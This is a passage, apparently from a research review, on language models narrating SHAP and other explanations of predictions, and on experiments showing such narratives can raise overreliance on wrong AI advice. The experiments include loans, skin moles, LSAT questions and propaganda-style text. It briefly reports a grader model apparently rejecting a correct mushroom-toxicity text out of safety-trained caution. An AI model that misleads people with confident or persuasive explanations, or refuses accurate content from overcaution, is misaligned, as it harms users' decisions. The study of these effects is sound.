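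Comparing a story with a human-written one was no better at detecting wrong signs. The usual method turns each text into a long list of numbers and scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The stories from correct tables scored about 0.92 to 0.93, and reversing the signs in the tables lowered this by at most 0.011. The score mostly reflected the fact that both texts still mentioned goals, fouls and attempts.

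### Explingo's Narrator and Grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) has a language model grade the text directly, without the extraction step. GPT-4o both writes the explanations, in a role called the Narrator, and grades them. The Narrator receives each input's name, value and SHAP contribution, a note on how to read them, and a sentence on what the model predicts. For one house, the list included a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07, and the Narrator wrote that the living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. The user can add a few hand-written explanations to the prompt as examples of the preferred style.

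GPT-4o, the Grader, receives the same explanation and the Narrator's text. It grades each text five times on three of the four scores, and each of these scores is the average of the five grades. The fourth score is calculated with a formula.

| Score | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether all the values, contributions and directions in the text are correct; leaving something out is allowed | 0 or 1 |
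| Completeness | 2 if every input appears with its value and direction, 1 if some of those details are missing, 0 if an input is missing | 0 to 2 |
| Fluency | How closely the style matches up to five hand-written examples | 0 to 4 |
| Conciseness | The number of words for each input | 0 to 4 |

Conciseness is 4 if the text has at most F × Lmax words, where F is the number of inputs and Lmax the longest acceptable description of one input. It is 0 at twice that length. In between, for a text of L words, it is

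4 × (2 − L / (F × Lmax))

With three inputs and a limit of 15 words per input, a 45-word text scores 4 and a 60-word text scores 2.67. Zytek and colleagues then multiply accuracy by 4 and completeness by 2, so each score has a maximum of 4 and the total has a maximum of 16.

To test the accuracy score, Zytek and colleagues wrote 50 texts and labelled 34 accurate and 16 inaccurate. Half of the inaccurate texts had a wrong value and half had a wrong direction. The Grader caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate texts and wrongly rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. An earlier version of its prompt had regularly missed wrong directions when the values were correct, and they revised the prompt until it agreed with at least 95% of their labels. They reported its agreement on the same 50 texts, so the Grader would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

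They had also planned a middle grade for texts that are accurate but misleading, but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. The Grader therefore has no grade for an error like GPT-4o's description of a +24.0 contribution as "slightly" raising the forecast for the house near Paris.

### Better style, more errors

Without style examples, the Narrator's texts scored 4.00 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.47 for fluency and 0.85 for conciseness. One hand-written example raised fluency to 3.62 and conciseness to 3.75 but lowered accuracy to 3.29. With five examples, accuracy fell to 3.11, meaning the Grader accepted about 78% of the texts as accurate. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the extra material complicates the task and that some hand-written examples may have contained errors.

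The results for one of their two sets of examples about PDF files suggest another reason. A predictive model estimated whether each file contained malware, and the hand-written examples used phrases such as "the large metadata size". The Narrator copied the phrasing, and the Grader gave all these texts zero for accuracy, at least in the settings for which the paper breaks down the scores. Zytek and colleagues attribute this to the Grader, which had no information about typical file sizes. But the Narrator didn't have that information either, so the examples led it to make claims about size that its prompt couldn't support.

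In another case, the Grader does seem to have been wrong. A mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour had both pushed the prediction towards "poisonous". The Narrator reported this correctly, but the Grader gave it zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made the Grader cautious about poisonous mushrooms. Another possible explanation is that the Grader relied on information about mushrooms from its training data instead of the table, much as the narrators did with the reversed signs.

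Explingo can also generate more examples itself, keeping only those that get full marks from the Grader for accuracy, completeness and fluency. One hand-written example with three generated ones gave the best total, 15.03 out of 16, with 3.80 for accuracy. It isn't clear that accuracy recovered, because the 3.80 is hard to reconcile with the paper's separate accuracy figures for the nine sets of examples, which average about 3.2 in its two best settings.

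Explanations can score well for style but poorly for accuracy. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored 3.91 for fluency and 3.81 for conciseness but 0.98 for accuracy when given three hand-written examples.

### A comparison of 660 explanations

Explingo used one language model and varied the examples. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, January 2026) varied four things at once, using the electricity data from the house near Paris. The forecasts came from a random forest, XGBoost (another method that combines decision trees), a small neural network, or SARIMAX, a classical statistical model whose coefficients a specialist can read directly. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or DeepSeek-R1 then wrote the explanation, using SHAP values, LIME values or no feature attributions, and one of eight prompting methods.

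SARIMAX had no SHAP or LIME condition, which left ten pairings of forecasting model and attribution method, or 30 cases across three test weeks. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were given all eight prompts for each case. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 only six, leaving out the two that ask for step-by-step reasoning because it always reasons before answering. This made 30 × (8 + 8 + 6) = 660 explanations.

Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness in judging how close the forecast would be. The scoring method, G-Eval, averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that gives a 40% probability to a 4 and 60% to a 5 produces a score of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6. The averages over the four criteria were as follows.

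| What varied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model | DeepSeek-R1 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29, Llama 3 8B 3.90 |
| Prompt | From 4.44 (merging seven drafts) to 4.01 (a six-step template, or step-by-step reasoning with examples) |
| Forecasting model | XGBoost 4.38, random forest 4.23, neural network 4.19 |
| Attributions | SHAP 4.28, LIME 4.28, none 4.24 |

The choice of language model mattered most, accounting for 20% of the variation in scores for accuracy and 50% for expert relevance. DeepSeek-R1's lead did not extend to accuracy, where it scored 4.71 and GPT-4o scored 4.73. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the judges' scores to limit this bias. But if GPT-4, the other judge, favoured GPT-4o because both are OpenAI models, averaging would still leave Llama 3 at a disadvantage.

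Better forecasting models got higher-rated explanations, except for SARIMAX. When no narrator was given attributions, explanations of SARIMAX forecasts averaged 4.10, lower than those for the random forest and the neural network, although SARIMAX accounted for more of the variation in electricity use than either. Lukassen and colleagues call this an interpretability paradox and suggest that language models were trained on less text about statistical coefficients than about feature importance. They present this as a hypothesis, and one statistical model and three weeks of data are too little evidence for a much stronger claim.

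SHAP and LIME had little effect on the ratings, and this deserves more attention than the paradox. Attributions significantly improved only expert relevance, where they accounted for about 2% of the variation. A narrator without attributions is given last week's electricity use and the time of year, but not how much either one moved the forecast, so its reasons are guesses. For lay relevance, judges considered whether the text helped a reader understand why the model made its prediction. Explanations without attributions still averaged 4.31, compared with 4.32 for those with SHAP values. The accuracy score couldn't reveal the guessing either, because judges were told not to penalise an explanation for lacking information that the narrator never had.

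### What chain-of-thought prompting did

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to reason step by step before answering. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that it "hurts rather than helps", because the plain prompt averaged 4.35 and the same prompt with "Think step-by-step" averaged 4.17. But only the first average includes DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring narrator.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 scored its overall average of 4.66 with the plain prompt. Then the other two narrators must have averaged

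(3 × 4.35 − 4.66) / 2 ≈ 4.20

which leaves a difference of about 0.03. The paper also has a fairer comparison, in which both judges ranked all eight prompts on 60 matched sets of explanations. There, step-by-step reasoning had an average rank of 3.71 and the plain prompt 3.92, with 1 the best. On this evidence, asking for reasoning made little difference.

Adding worked examples seemed to reduce accuracy. With four examples from other subjects, accuracy fell from 4.70 to 4.33 for the plain prompt and from 4.71 to 4.13 for the step-by-step prompt. Both comparisons used the same narrators with and without the examples. These results are consistent with the Explingo result, although the examples in Explingo came from the same kind of data as the task.

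Merging seven drafts into one explanation gave the best score, 0.09 points above the plain prompt, but used about seven times as many tokens. Language models gave all these scores to texts written by other language models. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured quality and not usefulness, which they examined later in *Quality Without Usefulness*.

### What readers found convincing

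Martens and colleagues asked people instead. They ran four surveys on the narratives that GPT-4 wrote for XAIstories.

In the first, 82 people recruited online saw images that a classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. They wrote their own explanation of each mistake and compared it with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 was told which part of the image changed the label when blurred, 75.4% of responses rated its explanation at least as convincing as the person's own. Without that information, the figure was 66.8%. As with the electricity forecasts, the explanations did nearly as well when the model had to guess the reason.

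The second survey had 66 lay participants, who found the SHAP-based narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases. They saw a description of the inputs but not the SHAP values, so they could not check the narratives. The third survey had 36 data scientists from the researchers' own network, who did see the SHAP values and found the narratives convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt more confident in their own understanding with the narratives, though 83.3% said they were likely to use them for a general audience. Five objected that the narratives made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one called this "postulating beyond the facts".

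In a loan story printed in the paper, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in his own house, although his data list his housing as rented. None of the four surveys measured how often such errors occurred.

The fourth survey tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people answered the same four questions about credit decisions twice, once with a SHAP-based story about one applicant and once with a SHAP chart for another.

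| Task | With story | With chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| Predict the effect of changing two inputs | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Make the credit decision | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. This is better evidence than a rating because the first three questions had right answers. However, the format may partly explain the largest gain, since the prompt told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary and the question asked readers to pick out a summary. The second question, where the gain was 16 points, is harder to answer from the format.

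Agreement with the model did not change at all. Agreement doesn't measure the quality of a decision, since the model can be wrong and a banker may have reasons to be stricter. The question might have shown whether the stories made people more likely to follow or reject the model's advice, but with 68 participants it would have detected only a fairly large shift. Martens and colleagues suggest that people understood the model's reasoning and still decided differently. They also write that XAIstories may ultimately support better decisions, but none of the surveys tested this.

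The same participants' answers on speed are a reason for caution about self-reports. When asked which format helped them understand a prediction faster, 72.1% chose the stories. On average, they took 10.6% longer with the stories than with the charts, though the difference was not significant.

Prose also scored higher for clinical explanations. In *NEURON* (2026), language-model narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgment, against 0.558 for the SHAP output itself. The gap was widest on "sensemaking" (0.793 against 0.270), where a paragraph would be expected to beat a list of numbers.

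### Experts and laypeople rate the same answers

Comparing a language model with a SHAP chart mixes two changes, from numbers to prose and from a program to a language model. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, kept the prose and changed the writer. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had questioned a dialogue system about a loan decision or a diabetes risk. The system had answered from templates. The researchers gave an OpenAI model the same question, explanation and earlier conversation, told it to use nothing else, and collected a second answer. (The paper names the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.)

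Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople saw the two answers side by side, in random order, and rated them from 1 to 5. The instructions told them to count any information not in the supplied context as incorrect, even if it was plausible.

| Rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
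| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness, as rated | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts and laypeople both found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful, but experts found them less correct. According to the paper's abstract, laypeople found them more correct, but the difference between 3.59 and 3.79 was not significant (p = 0.42). Laypeople mostly saw no difference in correctness, and they preferred the language model's answers overall, including the answers about SHAP values that experts rated poorly.

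Those SHAP answers sometimes said that an input had worked against the user when it had helped, or the reverse. The original system displayed SHAP values as a bar chart, and its designers had flipped the axis so that a positive bar always pointed towards a good outcome for the user. The language model received a text version of the chart with an explanation of the direction, but it sometimes went back to the usual convention, for example by treating blue bars as negative. As with the reversed SHAP tables, the prompt contradicted what the model would normally expect. The score of 2.35 therefore reflects one unusual chart format. When narrators in *How good is my story?* received ordinary signed numbers, they got at least 96% of the signs right.

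The other explanation types caused less trouble. When the source was a passage of text, such as one about glucose testing, experts rated the two answers about equally (4.52 for the template and 4.60 for the language model). For counterfactual explanations, the rating fell from 4.49 to 3.68 with the language model. Its answers sometimes added an assumption or omitted one of the conditions that would have changed the decision.

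Feustel and colleagues also measured agreement among the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For factual correctness, alpha was 0.018 among experts and 0.036 among laypeople. These figures come from the three most consistent raters in each group, so agreement among all the raters was presumably no better. Experts agreed much more about coherence (0.466) and usefulness (0.556).

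The experts saw a clear difference in correctness on average but hardly agreed with each other. Perhaps most of them noticed some errors in the language model's answers, but noticed different ones or judged the same ones more or less harshly. If so, the averages are informative about the set of answers, but one expert's rating is weak evidence about any single answer, and a company couldn't rely on a single reviewer to catch the bad ones.

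The study has other weaknesses. Some participants never saw the SHAP charts because of a technical fault, and only three experts and four laypeople rated everything. The significance test treats the roughly 125 expert ratings as independent, although they came from a small group of people. The templates were also rather stiff, which probably made the language model look better on style. These weaknesses don't easily explain the drop from 4.55 to 2.35, particularly as the researchers traced it to misread charts.

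### Whether LLM judges catch wrong numbers

When human reviewers disagree this much about correctness, an LLM judge is an attractive alternative. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much a judge's performance depends on having the source material. It used general text, such as news summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, rather than explanations of predictions. On one benchmark it measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5.

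Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Although their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, every judge scored higher with the source than any judge did without it. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its documents didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the documents, it pointed to a passage that gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

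A judge rating a SHAP narrative needs the SHAP table and probably little else. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source could still find 98% of the errors it could find with the whole source. Judges missed more errors when the source was placed among ten irrelevant documents.

Even with the source, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 still makes many mistakes. *C2-Faith* (2026), which plants errors in chains of reasoning, gives some idea of which ones a judge misses. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to catch a planted error when the step contained something it could check symbolically, such as a fraction or a sum. It tended to accept a wrong step written in the ordinary language of a proof, and to say that the step followed from the previous one. This suggests that a judge would be fairly good at catching wrong figures in a narrative, but worse at catching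 a wrong word like "slightly" or a false reason attached to a correct number.

A judge's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. If a hypothetical service sent out 1,000 explanations, 50 of them with a wrong number or direction, a judge that did as well as Explingo's Grader did on its 50 test texts would catch about 47 of the 50 faulty explanations and wrongly reject about 28 of the 950 good ones. Roughly 3 errors would reach readers, and more than a third of the rejected texts would be fine. A judge that is right 78% of the time on both good and bad texts would let 11 errors through and reject 209 good explanations.

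For checking figures and signs, it seems safer to have a language model extract the entries from the text and a program compare them with the table. The model can still misread the text, but it doesn't have to decide whether −0.051 and +0.051 are the same. The scores are then good enough to choose between two narrators that receive the same tables, provided the test includes some tables with surprising signs.

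Neither method can check the cause of a fault if the sensor summary isn't enough to determine it, as with the clogged strainer and the stuck valve.

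## Experiments on people's decisions

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers give some people an AI's suggested answer and an explanation, and give others only the suggestion. Comparing the first group with people who get no help isn't enough, because the suggestion alone often improves decisions a lot.

Experiments from before language models wrote the explanations had mostly disappointing results. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised clinicians' confidence and trust but not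 their accuracy. Some experiments did find gains, including one with a mushroom-picking task at a public art festival, which Leichtmann and colleagues reported in 2024. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which AI advice improved people's performance only when it came with similar examples, not with highlights on the most important inputs.

### How following advice affects accuracy

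People's accuracy depends on what they do with right advice and what they do with wrong advice:

accuracy = a × C + (1 − a) × R

Here, *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *C* is the share of its right answers that people follow, and *R* is the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one.

Take an invented AI that answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. People who follow 85% of its right answers and reject 40% of its wrong ones score

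0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.715

Suppose that with an explanation they follow 90% of the right answers but reject only 28% of the wrong ones. They now score

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.714

With the explanation, people follow the AI in 85% of cases instead of 78%, but they are right just as often as before. A researcher who measured only how often people took the advice might conclude that the explanation had worked.

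### Neutral text, persuasive text and propaganda

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people recruited online. Each participant saw tables describing real individuals, with a prediction by GPT-4o. Half judged whether a student would pass or fail a class, from 12 facts such as study time, absences and previously failed classes. The other half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year (the $50,000 threshold in the original 1994 data, adjusted for inflation). GPT-4o was right in about two-thirds of the student cases and about three-quarters of the income cases.

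In each half, 40 people saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral style, a persuasive style or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One explanation in the propaganda style describes a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The explanations appeared one word at a time to discourage skipping. Everyone made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each and then learned whether they had been right.

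GPT-4o made the predictions itself in March 2025, so the experiment tested a model explaining its own output rather than another system's. GPT-4o was prompted to give the prediction before the reasons, so the written reasons can't have led to the prediction.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that persuasive text would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.44). With 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small gain or loss. The results only partly supported a second hypothesis, that people would follow the AI more as the text became more persuasive. People followed it significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The difference for the persuasive text was not significant (p < 0.09), and the propaganda had less effect, perhaps because people found it silly.

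An unplanned analysis suggests a likely but untested reason why the increase in agreement did not improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. People who also saw explanations followed it more often overall, but much of the increase came from wrong predictions, as in the invented example above. In the XAIstories survey, by contrast, replacing a SHAP chart with a story did not change how often people agreed with the model, but the people with the chart already had an explanation.

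The three texts about the manager suggest how an explanation could make people worse at judging when to disagree. She worked only 28 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt that she earned $108,000. The neutral text says that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, the persuasive one that her hourly wage may be high, and the propaganda that short hours are a strategic choice. A participant who hesitated over her hours would have found a response to that doubt in any of the three versions. Apart from such general remarks, the texts only repeated information from the table on the same screen.

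Other exploratory results were weaker. Each condition had 80 people across the two datasets. The number who outperformed GPT-4o was 24 with the prediction alone, 25 with neutral text, 18 with persuasive text and 19 with propaganda. These differences were not significant, and luck plays a large part in who beats the AI in a set of 20 decisions. People who read the propaganda took longer to decide, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared.

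The feedback after every decision probably made it easier for participants to benefit from the explanations. Over 20 rounds, they could learn where GPT-4o tended to fail, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. A more obvious concern is that GPT-4o is an older model. Marusich and colleagues expect similar results from newer models because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, given the same prompts, wrote texts with a broadly similar pattern of sentiment and persuasiveness. However, they did not test those texts on people.

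### Letting people ask questions

A fixed paragraph may not address what a particular reader wants to know. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a conversation does better. In the experiment, 306 people judged ten loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. They first decided alone, and could change their decisions after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

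One group got only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and a form for trying out changes to the application. Two groups used the same tools through a scripted chat with buttons, and in one of these the chat steered people towards the inputs they had named as their own reasons. The last group could type any question to GPT-4, which chose a tool, ran it and explained the result in prose. A separate model made the prediction, so GPT-4 only explained it.

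| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat about own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
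| Average time spent | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.059). Every kind of explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI and more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Someone who accepted all the AI's advice without reading anything would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average.

The 11% figure for the GPT-4 chat is alarming but uncertain, because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations and the measure counts only those where the person had started with the right answer. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard group, but not significantly worse than either group with a scripted chat. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their registered plan. The study therefore provides good evidence that explanations increased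 overreliance, but weaker evidence that a language model increased it more than other explanations did.

He and colleagues write in their abstract that a conversation can give people a better understanding of the AI than a dashboard, but their own test did not support this. On questionnaires about understanding, the dashboard and the scripted chats did not differ significantly. For a more objective measure, the researchers asked people which three inputs mattered most to their decision and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's answers matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. This is an odd measure of understanding, because a person may know what the model relies on and still base their decision on something else. Still, the result does not support the idea that free conversation helps.

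Trust followed a similar pattern. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who got only the advice did. The GPT-4 group's ratings fell in between.

The explanation He and colleagues favour is an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a system better than they do. Consistent with this, people in their data who reported more understanding and trust were also more prone to overreliance. Fatigue might also have contributed, because the GPT-4 group spent an hour on ten loans, nearly three times as long as the group with only the advice, and tired people may stop challenging the advice.

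### Dog breeds and moles

Experiments with images differ because a narrative can point out something the viewer has not noticed. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds with the help of an image classifier. Each participant saw some of the classifier's answers with only a heat map of the image regions they were based on, and others with the heat map and a narrative by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. They also made people more likely to accept the classifier's wrong answers.

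In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues measured both sides of this effect in 623 people without medical training. Participants judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without help from a classifier, which was right on ten of the 12. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

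Help from the classifier raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group.

| Shown with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

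GPT-4V's explanations came with the largest gain and the largest loss. The overall differences among the four groups were not significant. But when the classifier was wrong, the GPT-4V text did significantly more harm than the prediction and confidence alone (p = 0.035).

The overall gain depends on how rarely the classifier failed. Compared with showing only the prediction and confidence, the text added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. Those effects cancel when

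4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a)

which gives a ≈ 0.58. On these figures, the text would improve average accuracy with any classifier that is right more than 58% of the time. That assumes people would react to a much worse classifier in the same way, which is doubtful, since they might notice its mistakes. It also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

People without training were poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right, people who read low-rated text from GPT-4V were about 12 points more accurate than people who saw low-rated heat maps, so they were following poorly explained advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT IMES's report on the same study, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

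GPT-4V rarely described symptoms that were not in the image. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V explained the classification by citing standard warning signs, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". An irregular mole can fit that description without being cancerous. The explanation described the image passably but still led people to the wrong diagnosis, because GPT-4V was explaining a conclusion it had been given. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.

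Some people may be more easily misled by a classifier's errors than others. Participants who misjudged both of the photographs that the classifier got wrong had been less accurate without help (65.8%) than the rest (72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need advice are also the easiest to mislead. But each person saw only two of the classifier's errors, so some of those participants would have misjudged both photographs without any help.

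Primary care physicians, who did a harder task in a separate experiment, were much less affected by wrong advice. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while others treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

### Logic questions and trust networks

The clearest gain from a language model's explanations comes from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten difficult logic questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Twenty students saw only the answers. Three other groups of 20 also saw either ChatGPT-5's explanations, explanations by a human expert, or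 the probability ChatGPT-5 gave to each option. Participants earned money for every correct answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

By the formula with a = 0.6, 16 points of the 24-point gain between the first and last rows came from following more of the right answers (0.6 × 26.7), and 8 points came from correcting more of the wrong ones (0.4 × 20). In the experiments on income, loans and moles, there was no similar gain from correcting wrong answers. The students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations also scored well above the 60% they would have got by copying its answers, which is unusual. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo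 and colleagues, also with LSAT questions, in which help from a language model improved people's answers but left them less accurate than the model alone.

The experiment was small, and its results on wrong answers come from only four questions. The advantage in accuracy was large and significant (p < 0.001). The advantage in correcting errors is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, probably by mistake in copying. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

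The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and barely changed after the explanation, at 48.8%. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

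People who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change again. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of five groups of 20 students a different kind of help, or none, from the start. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups that saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a heat map or probabilities made no significant difference. Students who read Claude's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055) and the probabilities came from a different model.

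*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports another large gain. The study tested whether language models can judge how far one member of a network trusts another. Twenty volunteers unfamiliar with the subject answered 12 such questions about Advogato, an online community whose members had rated one another. Each question appeared twice, once alone and once with step-by-step reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick. With the reasoning, the volunteers' accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

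Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations help people decide accurately, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. No group saw the model's answer without its reasoning. The researchers hid the final answer, but someone who follows the reasoning to its last step can usually infer it. In the visual-puzzle experiments, showing only the answer raised accuracy by 13 points in one and about 30 in the other, so the answer could plausibly account for the whole gain in Wang and colleagues' study. Participants also saw each question twice, which might have helped.

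The volunteers may still have learned from the reasoning, which would have shown them a method for judging trust across a network, for example that a chain of recommendations is only as strong as its weakest link. They needed a method and had none when they started. The reasoning would not have made them right every time, since the three models were right on only about 67% of the Advogato pairs in the main tests.

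### What separates the cases

How often the AI is right explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. It determines how much harm comes from following bad advice, and it is why the text about moles raised average accuracy while making errors more harmful. But the AI was right exactly 60% of the time in both the logic questions and the second set of visual puzzles, and explanations helped only with the logic questions. The AI was right more often about loans, at 70%, yet explanations brought no significant gain there.

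Whether the explanation gives the reader new information seems to matter more. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the census income data that Marusich and colleagues also used, people who saw the AI's prediction did better with similar examples than with highlights. An example adds facts about another person, whereas a highlight, like GPT-4o's paragraph about the manager, only draws attention to facts already on the screen. How the designer picks the examples presumably matters too. In the study of moles, the similar images always had the same label as the prediction, so they supported it whether it was right or wrong. People who saw these images lost more accuracy on the classifier's errors than people who saw only the prediction.

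Strictly speaking, an explanation of a logic question contains nothing new either, because the answer follows from the question, but it gives students a deduction they haven't worked out themselves. They can then check each step against the question and find any that are wrong. This may be why ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones.

Readers could check much less of the other explanations. A person without medical training can see that a mole is uneven but can't judge whether it is uneven in the way melanomas are. In the visual puzzles, people had to translate sentences back into shapes, and because Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, the researchers added the counts to its prompt. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that the mismatch between words and pictures contributed to the poor result. They caution that they can't isolate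 any one cause, because their experiments differed in the task, the model, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities. None of the experiments varied how easily people could check an explanation while keeping everything else the same.

A further difficulty is that a prediction about the future or a hidden fact can be wrong even when every figure in its explanation is right, as with the house near Paris, whereas a logical argument gives the right answer if every step is valid.

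## Experiments with language models standing in for readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and most test only one kind of decision. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), Lukassen and colleagues used language models as readers instead. This let them run five experiments on forecasts for the house near Paris and collect 2,730 judgments. The narratives came from a pipeline they had already rated highly for quality in *From XAI to Stories*.

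GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one narrative per forecast for 60 weekly forecasts. The same two models then acted as judges, with a prompt that described them as having a limited background in statistics. In most conditions, a judge saw the forecast, its inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's average errors, with or without a narrative. It then answered a question with a known answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of correct answers.

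| Task | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
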